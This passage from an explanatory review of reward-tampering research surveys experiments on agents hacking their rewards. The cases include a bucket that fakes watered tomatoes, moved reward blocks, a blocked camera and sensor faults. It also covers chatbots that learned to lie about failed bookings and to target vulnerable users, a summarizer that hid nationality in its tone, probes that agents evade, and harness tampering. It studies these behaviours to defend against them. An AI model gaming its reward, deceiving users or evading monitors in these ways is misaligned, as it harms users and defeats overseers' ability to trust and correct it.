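| Tomato Watering | keep tomatoes watered | stepping into a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | bring diamonds, not rocks | flipping a switch that makes each rock pay 10 |
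| Reacher, a robot arm | reach a target | keeping the tip in a small hidden region for 15 steps, which pays 50 |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | walk forward | hitting the ground hard at speed, which sets off a simulated sensor fault |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | run forward | running fast with the front end close to the ground, which sets off another |

For each task, they compared the MCVL agent with an ordinary learner and with an "oracle", an ordinary learner that trained on the true reward. A fourth agent stopped learning after its initial training. They ran everything with ten random seeds.

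The ordinary learners found the undeserved rewards and did the tasks badly. The MCVL agents finished close to the oracle on the true objective in all seven tasks. On the robots they did much better than the agent that had stopped learning, so they hadn't avoided the hacks just by no longer learning. In three of the gridworlds they reached good performance sooner than the oracle, perhaps because they rejected transitions that would have changed their behaviour abruptly early in training.

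A variant of Box Moving tested whether the method also discards legitimate rewards. In this variant, the agent could collect the extra 5 points while moving the box upward. The reward was as unexpected as before, but the agent accepted every transition and learned the best policy. An agent with a simpler filter, which made no forecasts and discarded every transition with a surprising reward, lost useful information and never reached the best performance in the original Box Moving task.

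A common alternative is to penalize an agent for straying from a policy its designers trust. Opryshko and colleagues calculated whether any strength of penalty would rank the oracle's policy above both the hacking policy and the trusted one. In Rocks and Diamonds, no strength worked for any of the ten seeds. In Absent Supervisor, some strength worked for 40% to 100% of the seeds, depending on how they measured the difference between policies.

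### Hack-free data and computing time

MCVL needs some initial experience without hacking to give the agent a sensible estimate to screen with. For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues built versions without the exploit. In Absent Supervisor, for example, the supervisor was always present during this phase, so the agent learned that crossing the punishment cell is always penalized. For the robots, they used random movements in the full task. The undeserved bonus was still available, but random movements almost never make a robot run fast enough to trigger the sensor faults, and they rarely hold an arm still over the hidden region.

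In Box Moving, an agent with no initial training hacked, like the ordinary learner. Agents avoided the hack in some seeds after 100 training steps in the safe version, and in all seeds after 300. Most of these agents had not yet learned the best policy even for the safe version, so a rough idea of what earned reward was enough to avoid the hack here.

The checks take time, although the agent ran them only when a reward surprised it. On the same hardware, average training times per seed were:

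| Robot | Ordinary learner | MCVL | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 75 minutes | 135 minutes | 1.8 times |
| Ant | 68 minutes | 206 minutes | 3.0 times |
| HalfCheetah | 65 minutes | 272 minutes | 4.2 times |

The differences come mostly from how often surprising rewards triggered a check.

### The bucket in the tomato garden

In Tomato Watering, the agent waters plants by walking over them. Each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, so it stays watered for about 33 steps on average. The agent gets reward for every tomato that looks watered. If it steps on the cell with a bucket, it puts the bucket over its head and sees watered tomatoes everywhere, although the plants haven't changed. Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning agents on this board in 2017, and both learned to use the bucket instead of watering.

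Using the bucket is input tampering, like taping pictures of diamonds to the lens, so freezing the reward model for the check does not help. If the agent simulates its own future observations, the policy of going to the bucket scores nearly perfectly, so the agent accepts the experience that leads to that policy.

Opryshko and colleagues found that MCVL prevented the hack only when they supplied a "non-delusional" transition model, a simulation that tracks the real plants. In that simulation, the tomatoes keep drying while the agent stands in the bucket. After the 30 steps of a scoring run, only about 40% of the initially wet tomatoes would still be wet. The forecast policy that uses the bucket therefore scores below the one that keeps watering, and the agent rejects the experience. They compare this to a person in virtual reality who still knows where their body is.

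This is a simple form of belief-based reward, in which the agent is given a correct world model. It also answers a question that Leike and colleagues raised about their own board, namely how the agent is supposed to know that the bucket is a trick and not an ingenious solution, like a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. The two could look identical in the agent's observations, but a model of the real plants distinguishes them, since only the sprinkler leaves them wet. However, the experiment doesn't show that an agent could learn such a model for itself from observations that the bucket sometimes falsifies.

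The sensor faults in the robot tasks sound like the same problem, and the MCVL agents rejected those without any special model. The Ant task imitates accelerometers that overload and report too high a speed when a robot's feet hit the ground hard. Whenever the contact force exceeds 400 and the robot is moving fast enough, the simulation adds ten times the force to the reward, or more than 4,000 points in one step. HalfCheetah imitates an optical speed sensor that reads too high near the ground.

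However, the simulated faults affect only the reward, not what the agent observes about its own body. The reward model has learned from ordinary movement, so when it receives accurate observations, it predicts an ordinary reward. The bonus is therefore unexpected, and a policy that collects it at the expense of walking gets a low score. In the tomato garden, the reward model receives the false information, so its prediction is wrong in the same direction as the observed reward.

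On a real robot, one overloaded accelerometer might feed both the reward and the agent's observations. The reward model would then receive the inflated speed and score it highly, and the robot would have the same problem as the agent with the bucket. The robot results are therefore good evidence about bonuses that don't appear in the agent's observations, but weak evidence about faulty sensors in general.

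### What a frozen reward model achieves alone

To find out how much the screening contributed, Opryshko and colleagues also tested a much simpler agent. It trained a reward model on the same initial data, froze the model, and then learned from its predictions instead of the observed rewards. It accepted every transition and made no forecasts. This agent did as well as the oracle in five of the seven tasks.

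That weakens the case for MCVL, which uses up to four times as much computing time to get the same result on those tasks, but it is more encouraging for the underlying principle. An agent that keeps its first reward model forever is about the simplest version of current-reward-function optimization, and Everitt and Hutter expected little difference between optimizing the current function and optimizing the initial one.

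The simple agent failed in Absent Supervisor, where nine of its ten seeds did worse than the oracle's worst seed, while MCVL matched the oracle. It also failed in Tomato Watering, where it got high observed reward but left the tomatoes dry. That second comparison is unfair, though, because the simple agent could not use the simulation of the real plants. So Absent Supervisor is the only task that clearly shows a large benefit from screening.

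A smaller problem appeared in Ant, where the simple agent exploited errors in its frozen reward model with one seed. The model predicted returns far higher than a robot could earn, while the robot's actual performance collapsed. A frozen reward model also can't learn about new, legitimate sources of reward, such as the harmless 5 points in the variant of Box Moving. Screening should matter more when the initial data leave out much of what the user wants, but the study has few such tasks.

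### Perfect simulators and mistaken starting points

Apart from the reward model, the agents had excellent information for their checks. In nearly all the experiments, they compared the two forecast policies in a perfect simulation that used the task's true dynamics. Opryshko and colleagues argue that an approximate simulation would be enough if it ranks the two policies correctly. In Box Moving, they replaced the true dynamics with a small network trained on 50 episodes of random exploration, and the agent did just as well. Nobody knows yet whether a learned model would work as well for the robots, where small errors can accumulate over a scoring run of 1,000 steps.

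The agents could also score policies from the start of an episode, which was necessary in Rocks and Diamonds. Once a rock was in the goal area, it could not be pushed out, so both policies always got the same score if the agent evaluated them from that point. Opryshko and colleagues suggest that an agent unable to return to the start could store earlier starting states and simulate from those.

The agents detected hacking less consistently when the Absent Supervisor board showed ten supervisors instead of one, although the change was purely visual. The reward model hadn't been trained on such boards before and made poor predictions about them. Removing two walls after the initial training had a similar effect.

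MCVL's most serious limitation is its dependence on the starting estimate. The data for that estimate can come from a safe version of the task, but building one requires knowing which exploit to remove. Random movement is a safe source of data only when the exploits are hard to find by accident. If the initial data already reward the wrong behavior, MCVL has no basis for rejecting it. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle around collecting boosts instead of finishing the course. A reward model that has learned to assign high reward to boosts would score circling highly, so MCVL would allow it.

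Screening can then keep the mistake from being corrected. Suppose the initial data taught the agent that rocks are worth 1 and diamonds 0, and the designer later corrects the reward. The first rock after the correction gives an unexpected reward of −1, which triggers a check. The copy that learns from this reward starts avoiding rocks, so the current reward model gives its policy a lower score, and the agent discards the correction as it would discard a hack.

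## Experiments with blocked cameras and corruptible feedback

An agent that screens its rewards can reject a corrupt one only if it already has a roughly correct idea of what the user wants. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved that every learning method needs some starting point of this kind. They also found that an agent can learn more safely if it can get feedback on one situation while in another. Later experiments built on this idea and on the idea of training the agent on one step at a time.

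### The robot in the shower

In their model, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)),$$

where $C_s$ describes how that state corrupts the reward. In most states, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. But suppose a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, $C_s$ returns 1 whatever the true reward is.

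The robot observes a high reward in the shower and a lower one for baking cakes. It can't tell whether the shower reward is corrupt, or whether the cake reward is corrupt and its user really wants it in the shower. The proof generalizes this. Every possible world has a mirror world in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1 - r$, but the corruption also differs, so that the robot observes the same rewards. If the robot earns $x$ points over 100 steps in one world, the same behaviour earns $100 - x$ in the other. Suppose the best possible total in the first world is 100 and the worst is 0. The robot then falls short by $100 - x$ in the first world and by $x$ in the second, so it loses at least 50 in one of them, and no learning method can guarantee a loss of less than half the worst possible one.

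Limiting the amount of corruption may not be enough to prevent large losses. Suppose an agent can move freely among ten places, at most two of them corrupt, and high true rewards are common. Everitt and colleagues showed that the agent can still lose 0.9 points per step, whether it maximizes observed reward or treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward, as a direct learner treats feedback. The second kind of agent settles on the place that looks best given its assumptions, but that place may have a true reward of 0.1 while the one that looks worst has a true reward of 1. Revisiting places doesn't help, because the observed reward at each place never changes.

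The agent's difficulty is that it learns about each state only while it is in that state, so nothing ever contradicts the shower's false reward. With *decoupled feedback*, the agent can also learn the rewards of other states. For example, a supervisor might evaluate a situation the agent isn't in, or the agent might read stories about what people value. Suppose there are two places, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the feedback an agent receives there:

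| Feedback | Received in place 1 | Received in place 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only about the agent's own place | place 1 pays 0 | place 2 pays 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| About both places | they pay 0 and 1 | they pay 0 and 1 | (0, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the two reports agree, and both could be wrong only if both places were corrupt. In other cases reports may disagree, so a general guarantee needs more of them. If at most $q$ places are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward as long as it can observe each one either from a place known to be safe or from more than $2q$ places, in which case it takes a majority vote. For example, seven places are enough when up to three are corrupt.

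This works well for a faulty sensor, where the error depends on the agent's location. It doesn't help if the same mistaken person supplies the feedback everywhere, because the reports then agree with each other but are all wrong.

### A reward stored in two blocks

Most simulated environments can't show whether an agent would tamper, because they deliver reward through a channel the agent can't touch. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a 3D environment without such a channel. Feedback passes through *registers*, physical objects in the same rooms as the agent. A typical register is a pair of blocks whose distance apart along one axis encodes a number. To give a reward of 1, the program places one block at the distance that encodes 1 from the other's original position, and the agent reads the distance between the blocks.

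The agent can pick up, carry or throw the blocks. Moving the block that the program repositions corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other block corrupts every later reading. The researchers keep the true reward separate and use it only to evaluate the agent.

In the Unlock Door task, small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks and carried them away, because moving the blocks changed the observed reward far more than any apple could.

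Kumar and colleagues had no principled way to tell deliberate tampering from clumsiness, since an agent may bump into a block by accident. So they recommend comparing each agent's corruption and true score with those of a baseline agent.

### Judging an action the agent didn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, by much the same DeepMind team, tests a remedy in this environment. The agents learn one step at a time from a supervisor's approval, a score for each action that accounts for its long-term consequences. If an ordinary approval agent moves a block, it corrupts the score for that same action and becomes more likely to do it again.

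A *decoupled approval* agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks the supervisor about the other, $k$. Carrying out $a$ may corrupt the supervisor's answer, but the agent uses the answer only to adjust how likely it is to choose $k$.

Write $\delta(s,k)$ for the true approval of $k$ in state $s$, and $c_{s'}$ for the corruption in the state $s'$ that $a$ leads to. The agent observes $\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$. A policy gradient method, which makes actions with high scores more likely, changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to this number times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, the direction that makes $k$ more likely. Because $a$ and $k$ are independent, the expected update splits in two:

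$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

The last factor is zero, because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \sum_k \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

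The corruption drops out, and on average the agent learns as if the feedback were accurate.

In a small example from the study, a good action has a true approval of 1 and a bad one 0, but taking the bad action adds 10 to the feedback. An ordinary approval agent observes 1 for the good action and 10 for the bad one, so it learns to prefer the bad one. If a decoupled agent takes each action half the time, the corruption adds an average of 5 to every answer. It observes 6 on average when it asks about the good action and 5 when it asks about the bad one, so the good action stays ahead by 1. In 95 of 100 runs, the decoupled agent preferred the good action more than 80% of the time, while the ordinary approval agent never did.

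For Q-learning, independent draws alone were not enough. The policy changes during training, and when it favours the bad action, the agent takes and asks about that action more often. High scores then become associated with questions about the bad action. The researchers corrected this by giving more weight to answers about actions the agent rarely asks about. In the same example, this raised successful runs from 15 to 98 out of 100.

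The proof assumes that the corruption adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. If a drug raised all of a user's ratings by 2 points, its effect would cancel out in the update. If it instead made the user give everything the maximum rating, the agent would learn nothing from the ratings. If the agent gives a speech that makes the user approve of speeches, the corruption raises the score for that action alone, so the agent can learn to give more speeches. The researchers call such actions self-aggrandizing and consider their assumption too strong for many real settings.

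### Who moved the blocks

In the Unlock Door task, the researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, reward through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary agent with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
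| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary agent with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% rate is roughly how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The decoupled policy gradient agent disturbed them no more often than that.

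Most of the improvement over the ordinary agent came from approval feedback rather than decoupling. An agent that learns from approval one step at a time has no reason to cross the room to reach a block, and approval agents without decoupling tampered only when their route to the apples passed one. Decoupling removed much of this tampering, but with policy gradients it raised the true score by only 0.3, which is within the variation between training runs. In a second task, the approval agents tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes with or without decoupling, perhaps because the researchers had trained that task's approver to disapprove of tampering.

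The tampering detector failed even though it had looked reliable beforehand. When tested on an ordinary agent that it hadn't seen in training, it stopped 98% of episodes. But an agent trained against it learned to spin between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without being stopped in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval doesn't need a detector, because the supervisor can be unaware that tampering is possible.

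The method needs a supervisor that can judge the long-term value of an action the agent may never take. In these experiments, the supervisor was a neural network trained with the true rewards, and the agents took about 100 million steps. No person could judge that many actions, and the study leaves open how to get accurate approval from people.

### One box or two

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) focused on tampering that takes several steps. Its Camera Dropbox task, based on a thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong, is a 4×4 board with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The user wants the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera at the other end of the row monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. But the agent gets 1 point for every box in the hole, minus 0.01 per step, so it can earn more by blocking the camera's view with one box and then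 pushing both boxes into the hole.

Suppose a plan that leaves the camera unblocked takes 6 steps and one that blocks it takes 15. The agent observes a total reward of 0.94 for the first plan and 1.85 for the second. The user's intended reward subtracts a point for the second box, so the second plan's intended total is −0.15.

Current-reward-function optimization wouldn't help here, because the present function already rewards getting both boxes into the hole. Belief-based reward wouldn't help either if it kept the same rule, since both boxes really are in the hole. The camera that the agent disables limits the damage from a badly written rule; it doesn't supply the reward function with false information.

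MONA stands for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. An ordinary agent learns to maximize the sum of its rewards over the whole episode, so a reward at the end reinforces the steps that led to it. A MONA agent in state $s_i$ learns to choose the action $a$ that maximizes only

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this judgment without seeing what the action eventually leads to.

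In the camera task, the researchers calculated $r^A$ from a policy that pushes in exactly one box. Suppose this policy needs 6 more steps to finish. After a useful step it needs 5, and the future is worth 0.95. After a step towards blocking the camera it needs 7, and the future is worth 0.93. Both steps carry the same immediate penalty of 0.01, so the agent takes the useful one. The comparison doesn't include the 1.85 points for the longer plan. The overseer doesn't have to recognize or penalize the trick, as long as it sees no benefit in moving a box in front of the camera.

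The approval agents in REALab also learned one step at a time but still tampered when a block was within reach. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that MONA can't prevent tampering that pays off within a single step. They used a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to control the current state and the approval of its current action. For instance, it could gain by misleading the overseer about what that action will do.

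With a standard neural network method, the ordinary agent ended up blocking the camera and collecting extra reward in 91.5% of episodes, and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent did the task as intended in 99.9% of episodes and never collected extra reward by blocking the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports these figures from data the original team released. When that team started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, training removed the behavior, so MONA does more than steer exploration away from it.

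### How good the approval has to be

The researchers also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimizes. With accurate approval, the agent did the task properly when it looked one step ahead and was more likely to block the camera when it looked further. They then added random errors to the approval. The difference in approval between a useful step and a wasted one can be as small as 0.02, so large errors can hide it, and an agent that looks only one step ahead often fails at the task. Looking further ahead helps the agent notice the real reward for pushing in a box. Even with large errors, some planning distances gave good performance without hacking, but a designer would have to find them without knowing how long the shortest hack is.

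An agent given no approval also needed to look further ahead to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than one given very inaccurate approval.

In another MONA experiment, a language model summarized loan applications, then used its summaries to decide whether to accept or reject them. Nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. An ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The MONA agent did about as well as it could without using nationality.

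The researchers then gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the outcome as approval in place of the overseer's judgment. The hidden signals returned because the agent learned which tone would lead the frozen copy to the right answer. Approval based on outcomes rewards whatever produced them, including tricks the overseer would not have approved.

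To test a more realistic overseer in the camera task, Heath trained two simple classifiers to predict whether an action belonged to intended behaviour or to hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task in only 11.9% of episodes. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and most settings had only one run. An agent that rarely completes the task has little chance to hack, so this result doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

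### What training reinforces

Current-reward-function optimization lets an agent plan any distance ahead but changes which function scores the future. Decoupled approval and MONA keep the scoring function and change what training reinforces. Decoupled approval separates the feedback from the action that might have corrupted it, while MONA stops later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps. Unlike a current-reward-function agent, an agent trained with either method doesn't need a model of the world or a reward function it can run on imagined futures, but someone has to judge for it where its actions are likely to lead.

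| Method | Tampering it discourages | Tampering it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimization | Rewriting the reward function | Corrupting what the function reads | The agent must be able to score imagined futures |
| Decoupled approval | Corrupting feedback, if this changes every answer equally | Actions that raise approval of themselves | Somebody must judge actions the agent doesn't take |
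| MONA | Any plan that needs several steps to pay off | Single-step tricks, including misleading the overseer | The agent misses good plans that the overseer can't recognize |

Current-reward-function optimization resembles decoupled approval in that it also separates the feedback from the action. The decoupled approval study points out that a current-reward-function agent can learn models of the world and the reward from past data, then plan entirely inside those models. What it does in an imagined future can't corrupt the real reward function.

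Taping four pictures to a camera lens would usually take several steps, so MONA would discourage it, even though current-reward-function optimization doesn't. But if the robot could tape on a picture and collect the reward in a single step, MONA would reinforce that too. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge. This is harder when actions are high-level instructions, such as running a program, because one instruction can contain an entire plan.

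How much MONA reduces an agent's performance depends on how much the overseer understands. If the approval correctly reflects the value of continuing with an expert's policy, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. But a MONA agent would have had trouble finding move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder. Missing such a move in Go brings no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is imperfect, a surprising move with a high score might be a brilliant idea or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They expected MONA to become necessary once people no longer could.

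## Corrupted measurements and manipulated users in language models

The language models behind public chatbots are not current-reward-function agents. Training makes them more likely to repeat replies that scored well, but they don't choose replies by scoring imagined futures with their present reward function. Studies of these models can therefore show which parts of a reward process a trained system corrupts, but not whether current-reward-function optimization would prevent the corruption.

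### Chatbots trained on thumbs-up

Companies usually pay annotators to rate a model's replies, but users will do it for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a model learns from users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, it talked with simulated users, whose messages and ratings came from other language models. The researchers then trained it to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and began another round with the updated model. The ratings served directly as the reward, so freezing the function that counted them would have changed nothing.

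| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | to encourage it |
| Booking assistance | wants a ticket, but the booking fails out of sight | to say that it succeeded, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Action advice | is unsure whether to try something harmful | to leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | reveals a political opinion | to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

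The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds, and they became more extreme as training continued. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became more harmful. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the models didn't need long plans to manipulate users. MONA's one-step restriction would not have helped in therapy talk, where the rating depended on a single reply.

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. That is plausible for the failed booking, which no user could see, but much less plausible for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Suppose 980 of 1,000 users reward sound advice and the other 20 reward encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 980 thumbs-up, and one that encourages everyone gets 20. A model that can tell the users apart can get all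 1,000 by giving each user the response they reward.

The model learned this third policy in training, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. It encouraged those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. The vulnerable users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them without that hint. A model has less opportunity to target paid annotators this way, because it usually knows nothing about the particular person who will rate it. It can still exploit weaknesses that most annotators share.

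### Filters that taught a subtler trick

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

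Standard tests of flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the manipulation. The manipulative models often scored about the same as the original model, and the difference disappeared when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety examples improved the scores, so a developer who relied on these tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked, but the model still gave harmful advice in therapy conversations.

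The researchers also had a therapy model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, but caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

An experiment with simulated users can't show how many real people would reward these replies. It does show that if a few would, and their messages distinguish them from other users, a model can learn during training to identify them. Williams and colleagues also point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions, though this is milder than encouraging drug use.

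### A diamond in a vault of code

When the booking failed, only the model received the error message. Overseers would like to recover that kind of information from the model. Paul Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra described this problem in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center and called it *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). In their example, an AI system removes a diamond from a vault and makes the sensors show that it is still there, but the system's internal state may record that the diamond is gone. An overseer who could read that record could withhold the reward.

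*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a test. *Measurement tampering* is a form of input tampering in which the agent corrupts several measurements together so that a bad outcome looks good. Their post *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* describes detecting it as probably the most important and tractable class of ELK problems, because the overseer can compare several measurements.

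They built four datasets:

| Dataset | What the overseer wants to know | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | whether a simulated diamond is still there after a program runs | the highest shine and hardness in the vault, and a printout of its contents |
| Generated stories | whether an AI in a story will reach its profit target | the bank's website, a call to the bank, and the transactions |
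| Text properties | whether a text meets a certain condition | three features of a rewritten version |
| Function correctness | whether a program does what its description asks | a set of test cases |

Each dataset has a *trusted* part, simple enough for people to rule out tampering, and an *untrusted* part, where they can't. Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector that separates *real positives* from *fake positives*. Every measurement is positive in both, but the outcome is good in a real positive and bad in a fake one. They used no labels marking which untrusted examples were real positives and which were fake.

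The score is the AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Learning from failed tampering

The best method overall learns to detect tampering from failed attempts. Suppose a program removes the diamond but fakes only two of the three measurements. The measurements disagree, so the overseer knows something is wrong but not whether the diamond is there. Roger and colleagues collected such cases and trained a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to distinguish them from trusted examples. They then applied the probe to untrusted examples in which all the measurements were positive. This works if the model's internal activity is similar in failed and successful tampering.

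On the diamonds, this probe scored 0.93. Another probe, which looked for examples unlike the trusted positives, scored 0.91. Roger and colleagues also chose a cutoff without using the true labels, aiming to let through 5% of the fakes, and the first probe let through 3.8%.

The results were weaker elsewhere. The first probe beat the simplest methods on the stories and text properties, but fell well short of a probe trained on the true answers. Nothing beat the simplest methods on function correctness. Failed tampering never leaves strong evidence in the text and function datasets, so this method has less to learn from. An agent that never failed at tampering would cause the same problem.

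Replacing the familiar words and symbols in the diamond programs with arbitrary letters barely changed the scores. Roger and colleagues took this as a hint that the models were mostly finding patterns unrelated to what they had learned about code. A high score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found a concept of "diamond" that would carry over to a real vault. The researchers also wrote or generated the tampering themselves instead of training a model to tamper, and nothing in the data was optimized to evade the detector.

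The approach also needs outcomes that several instruments can measure. The post gives the example of a power plant whose operators want to know whether it really generates electricity. One reader objected that most important tasks don't allow such robust and redundant measurements. That seems right for the therapy chatbot, since a gullible user who is asked three satisfaction questions may answer all of them wrongly.

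### Newer scores on the same test

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on two of the datasets in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, and the probe did better. It scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. They give the earlier scores as 0.95 and 0.86 (the 0.93 above comes from an appendix to the original study). The method was the same, so they suspect the improvement came from small differences in the model that predicts the measurements, and they warn against comparing the two sets of results directly.

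Their own method, ACE, addresses a problem that belief-based reward also faces: labels from cases where the sensors work can't be used to train a classifier to track the diamond rather than the sensors. ACE trains two classifiers to agree on the trusted examples and disagree confidently on some of the untrusted ones. Choosing the right classifier usually requires a few labels. Here, though, the designer knows that tampering makes bad outcomes look good, so the classifier that outputs "no" when the two disagree should be the one that tracks the diamond.

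ACE came within 0.01 of the best probe on the diamonds and clearly beat the simplest methods on the stories. It used no measurements from the untrusted examples, so it might still work against an agent that leaves no failed attempts behind. However, two classifiers can disagree about something irrelevant, and then neither necessarily tracks the diamond.

A broader approach looks for anything unusual inside a model. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two models to answer correctly when one group of names appeared in the question and to use a faulty rule when another group appeared. The detectors learned from easy questions with normal answers, then had to flag the faulty mode on harder questions. These were the best AUROCs on three of the tasks:

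| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.760 | 0.741 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. An earlier version of the test used only one name for each mode, and detection was usually easier there, probably because the detectors were partly responding to the name. Arithmetic with a planted quirk is also very different from real tampering. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may help when a missed case does little damage, but need improvement before anyone relies on them in high-stakes settings.

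### Does a probe reveal more than the answer does?

*Telling FIBS* (2026) also tested probes on eight models with hidden goals, comparing the models' lies about their own goals with honest denials of goals they didn't have. The probes read each model's internal activity at a follow-up question about whether it had answered truthfully. Their median AUROC was 0.91, but at a cutoff that wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers as lies, they detected only about 40% of the lies. If 10 of 1,000 answers were lies, the probes would flag about 4 of them, along with about 20 honest answers.

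The models' own self-reports did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.91 and 39% of lies caught. One model had a hidden goal with enterprise users but not with free users. The probe separated its denials of that goal from other, honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997 in the enterprise setting, where the denials were lies, and 0.745 in the free setting, where they were true. A probe that detected only lies should have scored about 0.5 in the free setting, so this one was probably reacting partly to the subject of the question.

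*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found a similar problem in the usual test, where a model writes out an answer and a probe is used to predict whether it is right. A simple classifier that used ten features of the visible text matched or beat the probes. The study did find some concealed knowledge when a model had to judge where an ant had ended up on a grid, a task that removed such clues. On short paths, the probe beat the measure it was compared with by about 0.12. On paths too long for the model to follow silently, the probe found almost nothing, because a probe can only recover a fact that the model has worked out.

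Probes can also fail because of how a model was trained. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports detection rates of 96% to 100% for a model trained as a "liar", but, as its title says, the probes missed "fanatics". If "fanatic" has its ordinary meaning, such a model believes what it says, so there is no lie for a probe to detect. If the therapy model's reasoning was sincere, it might pass such a test while harming its users. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to evade the paper's own detector and recommends using the detector only alongside other checks.

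If an overseer withheld reward whenever a probe found tampering, the agent would have a similar reason to evade the probe. The tampering detector in REALab looked reliable until an agent trained against it. The scores on the diamonds and stories don't measure how well a probe would detect tampering by an agent trained against it.

### Agents that rewrite the code that scores them

Some agents can edit the program that evaluates them, so they can rewrite their reward function much more easily than a chatbot can. A *harness* is the code around a language model that runs it, gives it tools and manages its memory. A self-improving agent changes its harness, tries the new version on a set of tasks, and keeps it if the results are good enough. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examined systems in which these changes could also affect the code that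 measures, records and compares results.

They classify each bad edit along two axes. The first is its role in the cycle:

- *execution*, which runs a version of the agent;
- *evaluation*, which scores the run;
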